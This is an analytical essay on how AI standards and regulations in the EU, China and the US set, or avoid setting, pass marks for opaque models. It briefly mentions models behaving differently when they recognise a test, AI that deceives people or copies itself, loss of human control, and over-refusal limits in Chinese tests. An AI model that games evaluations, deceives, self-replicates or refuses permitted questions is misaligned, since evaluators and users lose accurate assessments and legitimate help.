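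A and B divide the same 15 patients by different totals, which makes much of the difference between them hard to see. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. The standard could require every triage provider to report misses both per patient and per urgent patient, with an upper bound for each, without setting an acceptable level. The hospital could then compare the products and decide whether the extra checks were worth it. This requirement seems modest given that it keeps the standard flexible, and the committee could still add it.

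### Systemic risk in the Code of Practice

Probability estimates are least reliable for the most powerful general-purpose models, because some of the feared harms have never happened. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of someone using AI to create a biological weapon. The Act calls such large-scale dangers systemic risks. Providers can show how they manage these risks by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025.

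The code requires every signatory to examine four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over AI. Signatories still have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they mostly use risk tiers. They must define these tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

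For biological weapons, a model might reach a lower tier if it can explain published laboratory methods, and a higher tier if it can guide someone with basic training through the steps where beginners usually fail. The company tests the model on such tasks, identifies the tier it has reached, adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something, and applies matching safeguards. If the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it must not go ahead with development or release until it has reduced the risk.

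In effect, the code replaces an estimate of the probability of misuse, which nobody can make, with a test of what the model can do. This is similar to assuming that medical software will fail, since the company plans for misuse without predicting how often it will occur. But an attack also depends on materials, motives and skill. The tests may also understate the model's capability if the testers did not find the best prompts or the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. A result below the tier is therefore inconclusive, as is a clean run of trials.

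Like providers A and B, companies set most of these levels themselves, but they must send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can compare tiers across companies. By contrast, a provider following prEN 18228 keeps its criteria in a file that an authority may never request.

The code also relies on people inside the company to challenge the company's estimates. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The signatory must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. These duties are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe. For example, an outsider can establish whether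 the person responsible for assurance had access to the test results.

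## What standards prescribe when no pass mark can be set

A pass mark is the performance a product must achieve in a specified test, like the 300 g acceleration limit for bicycle helmets. AI standards consist mainly of process requirements, which specify what a provider must do and record, and they rarely contain pass marks. A standard might require the provider to choose a measure of accuracy, justify the choice and report the result. An auditor can check all of this without knowing how accurate the system should be.

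### What each substitute proves

Standards also prescribe documentation, declared metrics, logs and assurance cases. The table shows what each might look like for the emergency triage program from the previous section. The confidence interval in the third row is the range in which the true figure probably lies, given that the provider tested a limited number of patients.

| Requirement | Example | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
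|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A test plan that managers approve before testing | The provider followed its plan | Whether the plan was any good |
| Prescribed documentation | A list of data sources and their known gaps | The provider disclosed certain facts | Whether it knew of every gap |
| Declared metric with confidence interval | "Finds 94.5% of urgent patients (93.1 to 95.9%)" | Performance on patients like those in the test | Whether 94.5% is enough |
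| Logging | Input, output, time and model version for each patient | What the program did in a given case | Whether it was right |
| Assurance case | An argument from test results to a safety claim | Which evidence supports which claim | Whether the argument overlooks a hazard |

A provider that builds on another company's model may struggle with the documentation. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into questions for the provider of a recruitment system. The Act makes that provider responsible for the finished system, but some of the questions may require technical information that only the supplier of the underlying model has.

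Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what logs must record, including the model's version and any outside tools it called. If a faulty update ran for a week in a department with 50,000 patients a year, the hospital could use the logged version number to find the roughly 960 people the update had assessed.

### An assurance case for a stop-sign detector

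An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through one for a neural network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. It follows ISO/PAS 8800, the specification in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In shortened form, the argument runs:

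1. **Claim:** the network detects stop signs well enough for this car on British roads.
2. **Safety requirement:** engineers start from the number of missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. From the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, they conclude that the network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it.
3. **Test criterion:** they translate this into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how well the network finds, classifies and locates signs. It must hold in rain, fog and glare, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
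4. **Data:** about 52,000 images from German roads represent what the car will see. The camera is comparable, the team has removed signs that Britain does not use, and it has added artificial rain.
5. **Result:** on test images that people outside the development team assembled, the chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

An outsider can challenge each step. A network could meet the 95 per cent requirement as worded by missing one frame in 20 at every sign, which is harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 altogether. Removing German signs does not add the British ones that Germany lacks. The engineers want the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog, so they also need to link the haze scale to real fog. If they cannot, they can narrow the claim, for example by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain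 density of fog.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with constructing this argument. The order matters because engineers who write the argument last may simply defend what they have already built. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An assessor should therefore look for reasons the claim might be false, as well as checking that every part of the argument has evidence attached.

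### When the same test gives different results

Evidence of this kind has to be repeatable, but many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open language model the same question 1,000 times with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group affected the order in which it added numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits and occasionally change which word the model chooses. When the team rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

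Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation. Identical outputs would be a poor requirement, since a model could always give the same answer to the same prompt but change it when a user adds a comma. Under their definition, a laboratory would first fix the software version and random seed to get a baseline. It would then vary what changes in real use, such as the hardware, and report how much the result changes.

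Here is an invented example. Two laboratories each run the triage program five times on the same 1,000 urgent cases and count how many it marks as urgent:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 942 | 948 | 939 | 951 | 945 | 945 | 4.7 |
| Laboratory B | 940 | 946 | 950 | 943 | 936 | 943 | 5.4 |

The standard deviation measures the spread between runs. If a standard allows a standard deviation of up to 10 cases and a difference of up to 10 between the laboratories' means, the result is reproducible, although the outputs differ from run to run.

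These limits do not show how the program would do on another 1,000 patients. For that, the laboratory needs the confidence interval:

94.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 1,000) = 94.5% ± 1.4 points

Testing more patients would narrow this range, but running the program more often on the same patients would hardly do so. Because results vary between runs, a provider could also report only the most favourable one. If a customer demanded 94 per cent, laboratory A's third run would fail and its fourth would pass comfortably. A standard therefore needs to fix the number of runs in advance and require the provider to report all of them.

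The total can also stay stable while individual patients' results vary. The program might find 900 of the patients every time, miss 20 every time, and find each of the other 80 in just over half the runs. The total would stay close to 945, but the result for those 80 people would depend largely on chance. To protect them, a standard must also limit the share of patients whose result changes between runs.

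### Which changes need a new assessment

Providers also change their models on purpose. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Extending the triage program from adults to children clearly alters its purpose. It is harder to tell when a loss of accuracy affects compliance if no document specifies how accurate the program must be. The obvious reference point is the set of figures the provider originally declared.

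Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it must test periodically and what calls for formal reassessment. The provider would write down the decision rule in advance. For the triage program, it might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The mix of patients shifts but the model stays the same | Repeat the structured tests |
| The provider retrains the model as planned at the first assessment | Repeat all tests and apply the original limits |
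| A supplier replaces the underlying language model | Reassess, unless the original plan covered this |
| The provider extends the program to children | Reassess |

A retrained model needs the full set of tests, even if the provider meant to fix only one fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the ISO/IEC report TR 5469, explains why. In ordinary software, engineers try to keep safety measures separate so that they can check each one on its own. In a learned model, training data added to reduce one risk can disturb what the model learned about another. For example, adding more cases of chest pain could make the triage program worse at recognising strokes.

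The limits must also be set relative to the version that passed the first assessment. If each update could lose one percentage point against the previous version, five updates could take the program from 94.5 to 89.5 per cent without breaking the rule. Test cases also become less useful with reuse, because a provider that repeatedly picks the update with the best score on the same 1,000 patients will gradually fit the program to those patients.

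Regulators and standards bodies differ on how much change to allow. In its example classification, TR 5469 allows learning during use only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers submit a change control plan that describes future updates, how each will be tested and what results it must achieve. Manufacturers can then make those updates without a new application. This approach resembles the AI Act's exception for planned changes, and it works only if the plan contains limits that an outsider can check. Under the Act, a deployer, such as a hospital, that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

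### Pass marks set sector by sector

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. A horizontal standard, which applies to AI in every sector, would name families of tests, such as tests on unfamiliar inputs or checks that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A sectoral standard would select from these tests and set the pass marks. For example, a clinical triage standard could require a minimum sensitivity (another name for recall) and a minimum specificity, meaning the share of healthy people the system clears. A railway standard could reuse the same tests with different limits.

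The clinical standard would also have to state how common the disease is. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent and one person in ten is ill, half the alarms are correct. If one person in 100 is ill, only about 8 per cent are. A horizontal standard could explain this calculation but could not specify which rate of illness to use.

The proposal only partly describes current practice. In road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 requires every test case for an AI component to have pass and fail criteria, but the 0.90 and 80 metres above are Hawkins's figures for one imagined car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms. The numerical limits apply to the whole car. Under UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking, a car approaching a stationary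 car at 40 km/h must avoid hitting it, and one approaching at 60 km/h may hit it at no more than 35 km/h. The test is the same whether or not a neural network controls the brakes.

General functional safety, the discipline behind emergency stops and other protective systems, follows a similar pattern. Its main standard, IEC 61508, sets failure rates for safety functions. At the second-highest level, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. For software, the standard recommends development techniques but sets no error rate. TR 5469 doesn't set one for AI either. Under it, developers derive acceptance criteria and justify them in an overall argument, such as an assurance case. It assigns AI with no known adequate safety methods to Class III and offers no route to approval for using such AI in a safety function.

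ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this report into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because gaps in existing functional safety standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside those standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

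Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to aircraft systems, and DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. It instead lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. Some objectives concern how much of the code the tests must run. Meeting them shows little about a neural network, because a handful of inputs can run nearly all its code. EASA's proposals for learning assurance likewise leave the applicant to define performance metrics for its model.

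Standards for medical devices come closest to the layered proposal. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 contain no performance levels, but standards for particular devices do. IEC 60601-2-4 covers defibrillators, including those that determine automatically whether to give a shock. The software in these automatic devices must recognise more than 90 per cent of recordings of ventricular fibrillation, a deadly heart rhythm, and must withhold the shock for more than 95 per cent of rhythms that do not need one. A neural network would have to meet the same marks as any other program. The drafters could set these marks because the device makes one decision, experts largely agree on the right answer, and both kinds of error have known consequences.

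Pass marks for AI components are therefore possible for narrow tasks, but few sectors have written them. The Commission's request for AI Act standards covers only topics that apply across sectors. CEN/CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* will explain how those standards relate to each other and to the Act, but will contain no requirements.

### Value choices left to the provider

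Until sectoral standards exist, the provider makes most of the choices, including which risks to accept. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, to show how many value judgements these choices involve. The provider selects metrics, decides how to combine them, chooses the test data and sets a threshold.

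Combining metrics can hide a judgement completely. The widely used F1 score merges recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program with a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent has an F1 score of 0.72. A program with those figures reversed has the same score but misses 40 per cent of melanomas instead of 10 per cent. Thresholds also depend on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, but that a lower level may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a family doctor.

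The Act requires providers to justify their metrics but does not specify what makes a justification good. A one-paragraph defence of the F1 score could satisfy an auditor who checks only that a justification exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn of such superficial compliance. They think a universal pass mark cannot work across so many uses, and instead want providers to report metrics separately and document the value judgements behind them. A process standard could require both, so their criticism is mainly a case for a more demanding process.

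Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that a provider can train many models with similar accuracy that make their mistakes on different people. Even separate metrics would not reveal the provider's choice among these models. The paper measures disagreement about one person with a conflict ratio, which is the number of models on the minority side divided by the total. If 90 of 200 loan models would refuse an applicant and 110 would accept, the ratio is 0.45, and the applicant's result depends heavily on which model the provider happened to choose.

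They tested this on data from COMPAS, the American program for predicting new arrests. With 500 alternative models, about 48 per cent of people received at least one conflicting prediction. A complete search of one class of simple models found more than two million comparable ones and raised the figure to 52 per cent. This measure counts a person even if only one model gives a conflicting prediction, so it overstates how many cases could easily go either way. "Comparable" can also be a loose term, since another of their experiments, on employment data, included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

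Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers supply a tool for calculating the conflict ratio and that deployers refer high-conflict cases to a person. They base this partly on the Act's call for information on performance for "specific persons". That reading is debatable because the phrase continues "or groups of persons", but the proposal is sound without it. The calculation needs only a modest number of extra models, and a standard could require it without deciding how much conflict is acceptable.

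### Standardising before the science settles

Other critics worry that standards will lock in methods too early. TR 5469 describes MagNet and Defense-GAN, two defences against deliberately altered inputs, and notes that researchers have found conditions in which both fail. If a standard had required either one when it was new, providers would have had to install a defence that attackers could defeat. Guided backpropagation would have been an equally poor choice, because this explanation method drew nearly the same picture for a trained network and a partly randomised one. NIST's 2024 plan for international work on AI standards separates topics that are ready for standardisation from those that need more research.

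International standards bodies have provisional documents for this situation. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO must review after three years and cannot keep in that form indefinitely. TS 22440 will be a technical specification, another form meant for subjects still under development. Neither form can provide a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that requires a harmonised standard, which must be a full European standard.

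Defenders reply that a process standard does not need settled methods. Bisconti and Galisai concede that their proposed requirements would not solve AI safety, but argue that the requirements would let people compare systems, notice when an update makes a system worse and hold providers to their claims. They add that such instructions are not new in engineering. Aviation's software guidance began in the early 1980s as a description of good development practice. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases.

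This history supports starting with process, but it doesn't show that pass marks will follow. Four decades later, aviation's guidance still sets no failure rate for software. Other fields began with numerical requirements because they had the science to set them. The American boiler code of 1915, for example, could specify the thickness of steel plates because engineers knew how to calculate their strength.

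Defibrillators suggest that providers need to report performance in the same way before a committee can set a pass mark. In 1997 an American Heart Association task force recommended how manufacturers should report the performance of their rhythm-recognition software, including the minimum number of recordings of each rhythm, and what levels that performance should reach. Results became comparable because manufacturers all counted the same things. The AI Act's public database will help, since it will include the instructions for use, with their accuracy figures, for most Annex III systems. But if one triage provider reports an F1 score, another reports recall and a third reports its best run out of five, a later committee will not be able to derive a pass mark from those figures. The standards on accuracy and robustness could prevent this by prescribing a common reporting format, even if they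 do not set a required level.

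## Conditions of entry in China, the United States and private contracts

China already sets pass marks for one kind of opaque model. Before a company launches a chatbot or similar service for the Chinese public, it must assess the service's safety and file it with the government. In one of the tests, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of listed kinds of harmful content. The United States has no general requirement for approval before sale, although some states reward companies for following voluntary guidance or make developers publish safety plans. Customers and insurers in any country can also set their own conditions.

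### Filing a generative AI service in China

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The duty applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes most chatbots. A hospital that used the pneumonia network only for its own doctors would not need to file it.

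The Interim Measures contain no tests. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published tests in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A national standard with almost the same content, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so following it is formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

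Under the 2024 document, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider writes test questions, compiles lists of forbidden keywords, and tests its training data and its model. It may hire an outside assessor to do this.
2. For every provision, it records whether the service conforms, does not conform, or falls outside the provision. If it has used a different measure with the same effect, it must supply proof.
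3. If the provider did the work itself, its legal representative signs the report, together with the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for the legal part.
4. The provider submits the report when it files the service with the authorities.
5. Officials review the filing before the service launches.

Neither document states that one failed test keeps a service off the market. Under TC260-003, an assessment can conclude that a service meets the requirements only in part, which leaves the decision to officials. Officials also seem to test models themselves. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they were putting their own questions to models, and quoted an employee whose company had failed the first time without learning exactly why. This "filing" works much like a licence. According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

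The condition can also affect companies that never file. TC260 required providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities, which would exclude most foreign models. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, but officials could still apply it when they review a filing.

### What the Chinese pass marks measure

The tests look for 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

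The provider writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw out such content, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It writes at least 500 more that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. It should update these question banks every month. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. The Standardization Administration of China gives these samples and marks:

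| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
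| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

TC260-003 set these marks as requirements. The 2025 standard keeps only the 90 per cent mark in its main text and moves the others to an appendix of reference methods. The main text also bars any data source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy" content.

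The last row of the table limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer, because a model that refused almost everything would do well on most of the other tests. These questions cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects. The drafters limited both kinds of error, as the defibrillator standard does.

The draft ISO/IEC robustness standard describes the tests and lets the provider set the threshold. The Chinese standard fixes the threshold but lets the provider write much of the test, including the questions, so two companies could both report 92 per cent after asking questions of very different difficulty. The Chinese standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, but it does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the later assessment, so a high score might show only that the model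 had learned the answers.

An average over many risks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a model promotes ethnic hatred in reply to every question on that subject but handles all other questions perfectly. In banks of the minimum size, the subject accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions that test answers and 20 of the 500 that test refusals. The model would score about 97.5 per cent and 96 per cent respectively, and would probably pass. By contrast, a bicycle helmet fails if a single impact exceeds the limit.

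A model can also pass by chance. One that would refuse 93 per cent of all the questions it should refuse has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching the required 95 per cent on a sample of 300. If each attempt used new questions, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The standard does not limit the number of attempts or require the provider to report them all.

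The 90 per cent mark measures the content of answers to questions that are meant to provoke bad ones, so it does not mean that one answer in ten is harmful in ordinary use. The measure depends on assessors agreeing about what is harmful, and they would probably agree more often about pornography than about content that harms "the national image".

The requirements omit much of what the earlier sections covered. A loan model that refused every minority applicant in polite, neutral words might produce no discriminatory content. Providers must monitor inputs for attacks, but no test measures how the score changes when someone rewords a question. They must publish a summary of the models and algorithms they use, but need not explain individual outputs. For accuracy in general, the reference method checks only that the provider has taken technical measures to improve it.

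The marks also don't cover the most extreme risks. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits this passage. TC260 discusses such dangers in a separate governance framework, which is guidance.

The 2025 standard's translators write in a note to the English edition that it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Still, the standard shows that a government can set pass marks for an opaque model if it limits them to things people can count in the outputs and accepts a fairly rough test. European drafters could copy the fixed sample sizes and the two-sided limits without the list of forbidden content.

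### China's part in international standards

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led work on 78 international AI standards. According to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular fields such as smart cities and manufacturing.

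The total includes unfinished standards. Fu (2026) reports in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* that a standard on running smart cities has only just become a formal project, while the first part of a series on predicting when machines need maintenance has already been published. The regulator is also having 78 of China's national standards translated into 12 languages. These are separate from the 78 international standards, and translation alone does not give them international status.

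Fu quotes an official of the China Electronics Standardization Institute as saying that EU bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. This may well be true, but following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The regulator also said that a guideline on the risks of generative AI, written with several other countries, was the first international standards proposal on governing the technology. The guideline is probably ISO/IEC TS 25568, which Portail Qualité lists as guidance still under development. Guidance would not require other countries to apply China's pass marks, and many would reject a test based on socialist core values anyway.

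### American guidance with legal effects

American law has no equivalent of the Chinese filing. A company can generally launch a chatbot or a hiring program without federal approval, though some products, including many medical devices, need approval under older laws.

A federal order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review of the most powerful models before release. Developers can give national security agencies early access, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed a framework for testing these models in August and had still not published it in September.

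Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the arrangement is nevertheless a de facto licensing system, and that it remains unclear which models it covers and who may see the framework. Companies may well treat a voluntary review as compulsory if they fear the consequences of declining. But an unpublished test is defective as a standard, because no outsider can repeat it or judge whether a model passed.

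NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is public and voluntary, but it gains legal force when a state law gives companies a benefit for following it. Texas does this in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and prohibits certain deliberate acts, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework.

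Suppose a recruitment company finds in such a review that an employee has deliberately set its software to reject women. The company has a defence if it follows the NIST profile closely enough. Without a defence, it could face a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it cannot correct. The profile lists more than 200 suggested actions but no pass marks, so a court would have to decide how many are enough for substantial compliance.

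Following NIST gives a company only limited extra protection. The same section protects a company that discovers the violation through its own testing or through a complaint, whether or not it follows NIST. The state attorney general must also give every company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. An unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove intent to discriminate, so a company whose opaque model discriminates by accident probably doesn't need the defence.

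Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. If NIST made similar changes to the profile, companies would have to manage fewer risks to qualify for the defence.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required risk management programmes for high-risk systems, and LawFuel says these had to align with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the programme requirement and the old law's affirmative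 defences. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST. It requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. If a system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job or a loan, the deployer must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can also ask for human review, which the deployer must offer as far as commercially reasonable.

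Under Colorado's new law, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, which is difficult to provide for a deep network. The law does not prescribe a method, although the attorney general may adopt rules that clarify the requirement. A company that closely follows NIST's guidance currently has a defence in Texas but gains no specific benefit under Colorado's law.

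### Published safety plans and audits of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes largely shared duties to publish a framework for managing severe risks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

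The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the starting dates and reporting deadlines in this table, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the audits and the protection of whistleblowers:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
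| Reports of critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California's law is the clearest about standards. A large developer must describe how it builds national and international standards into its framework, and how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer sets its own thresholds for this decision. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Publishing the report is a condition of entry, but the state does not approve the model.

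DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for transparency in these laws. A company that sells in every state has little reason to write a different framework for each one, so the strictest requirements may spread to other states in practice.

Illinois goes furthest because it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their claims. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and assess the company's internal controls. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

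Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay any model that scores above 60. An auditor with access to the records could find that the company skipped the test for one model or released another that scored 65. Such an audit would improve on the company's own assurances.

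However, the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and the company writes its own framework. If a threshold of 60 is too lenient, a company that keeps every model below it could still receive a clean report. Auditing standards will not settle the right threshold, because they developed mainly for financial accounts, where auditors can compare the company's figures with invoices and bank statements. A capable auditor could still criticise the threshold in the published report. Buyers and regulators would learn more if auditors also repeated some of the tests.

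### Certificates in procurement

A customer can require something that no law requires. A hospital may accept bids only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or give those suppliers extra points when scoring bids. Since 2024, Microsoft has asked for the certificate from some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had obtained one by early 2025.

An accredited certification body first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. It returns for shorter audits at least once a year, and the certificate normally lasts three years. The certificate states its scope, which may be one product line or one department, so a hospital should check that the scope includes the system it is buying.

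Such a certificate confirms that the company's management system for AI met the standard at the time of the audit. It is not direct evidence of how a model behaves. The auditors may confirm that the company tested the pneumonia network and that a manager approved the results, but they need not run the network on any X-rays themselves. Under the international rules for certification bodies, companies may not put a management-system mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product itself conforms.

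The certificate can still be useful as evidence about support after the sale, because a supplier that keeps good records is more likely to know which version of a model a hospital is running and to respond when someone reports a fault. But a hospital that excludes every supplier without a certificate may reject a more accurate network from a company that has not had time to get one. The hospital would do better to test all the bidders' networks on the same set of its own X-rays.

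A private hospital chain can insist on one certificate and refuse alternatives, but public buyers in the EU have less freedom. Under procurement law, they must recognise equivalent certificates from other member states. If a bidder could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own, they must also accept other proof of equivalent measures.

### What insurers need to know

Insurance becomes a condition of entry when a customer's contract requires the supplier to have liability cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If the only affordable policy contains such an exclusion, the supplier may be unable to sign the contract, even if no authority has objected to its product.

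Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model before insuring it. For example, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent could trigger a payment, so the supplier and the insurer need to agree on how to measure accuracy before they sign.

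An insurer has more reason than a certification body to care about results, because it pays for the failures, but it has the same lack of data on rare harms. If the emergency triage program handles 3,000 patients without a serious mistake, the rule of three excludes only rates above one in 1,000. A department with 50,000 patients a year could still have 50 claims, which would come to €5 million if each mistake cost €100,000. After 300,000 patients without a serious mistake, the corresponding figure is €50,000. An insurer with data from only the smaller trial will probably charge a high premium, cap what it pays, or refuse cover.

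Insurers do not seem to have settled on one required certificate. They may ask whether a company follows NIST guidance or has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since the answer can reveal careless management. But neither provides a failure rate that insurers could use to calculate a premium.

### When a national standard becomes a trade barrier

A company shut out by a foreign country's AI standard may ask its own government to challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The main rules are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which distinguishes technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are voluntary. The agreement also covers procedures for assessing conformity.

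Four of its rules matter most for compulsory requirements:

- Under Article 2.1, a country may not treat imported products less favourably than similar domestic ones.
- Under Article 2.2, a regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or national security.
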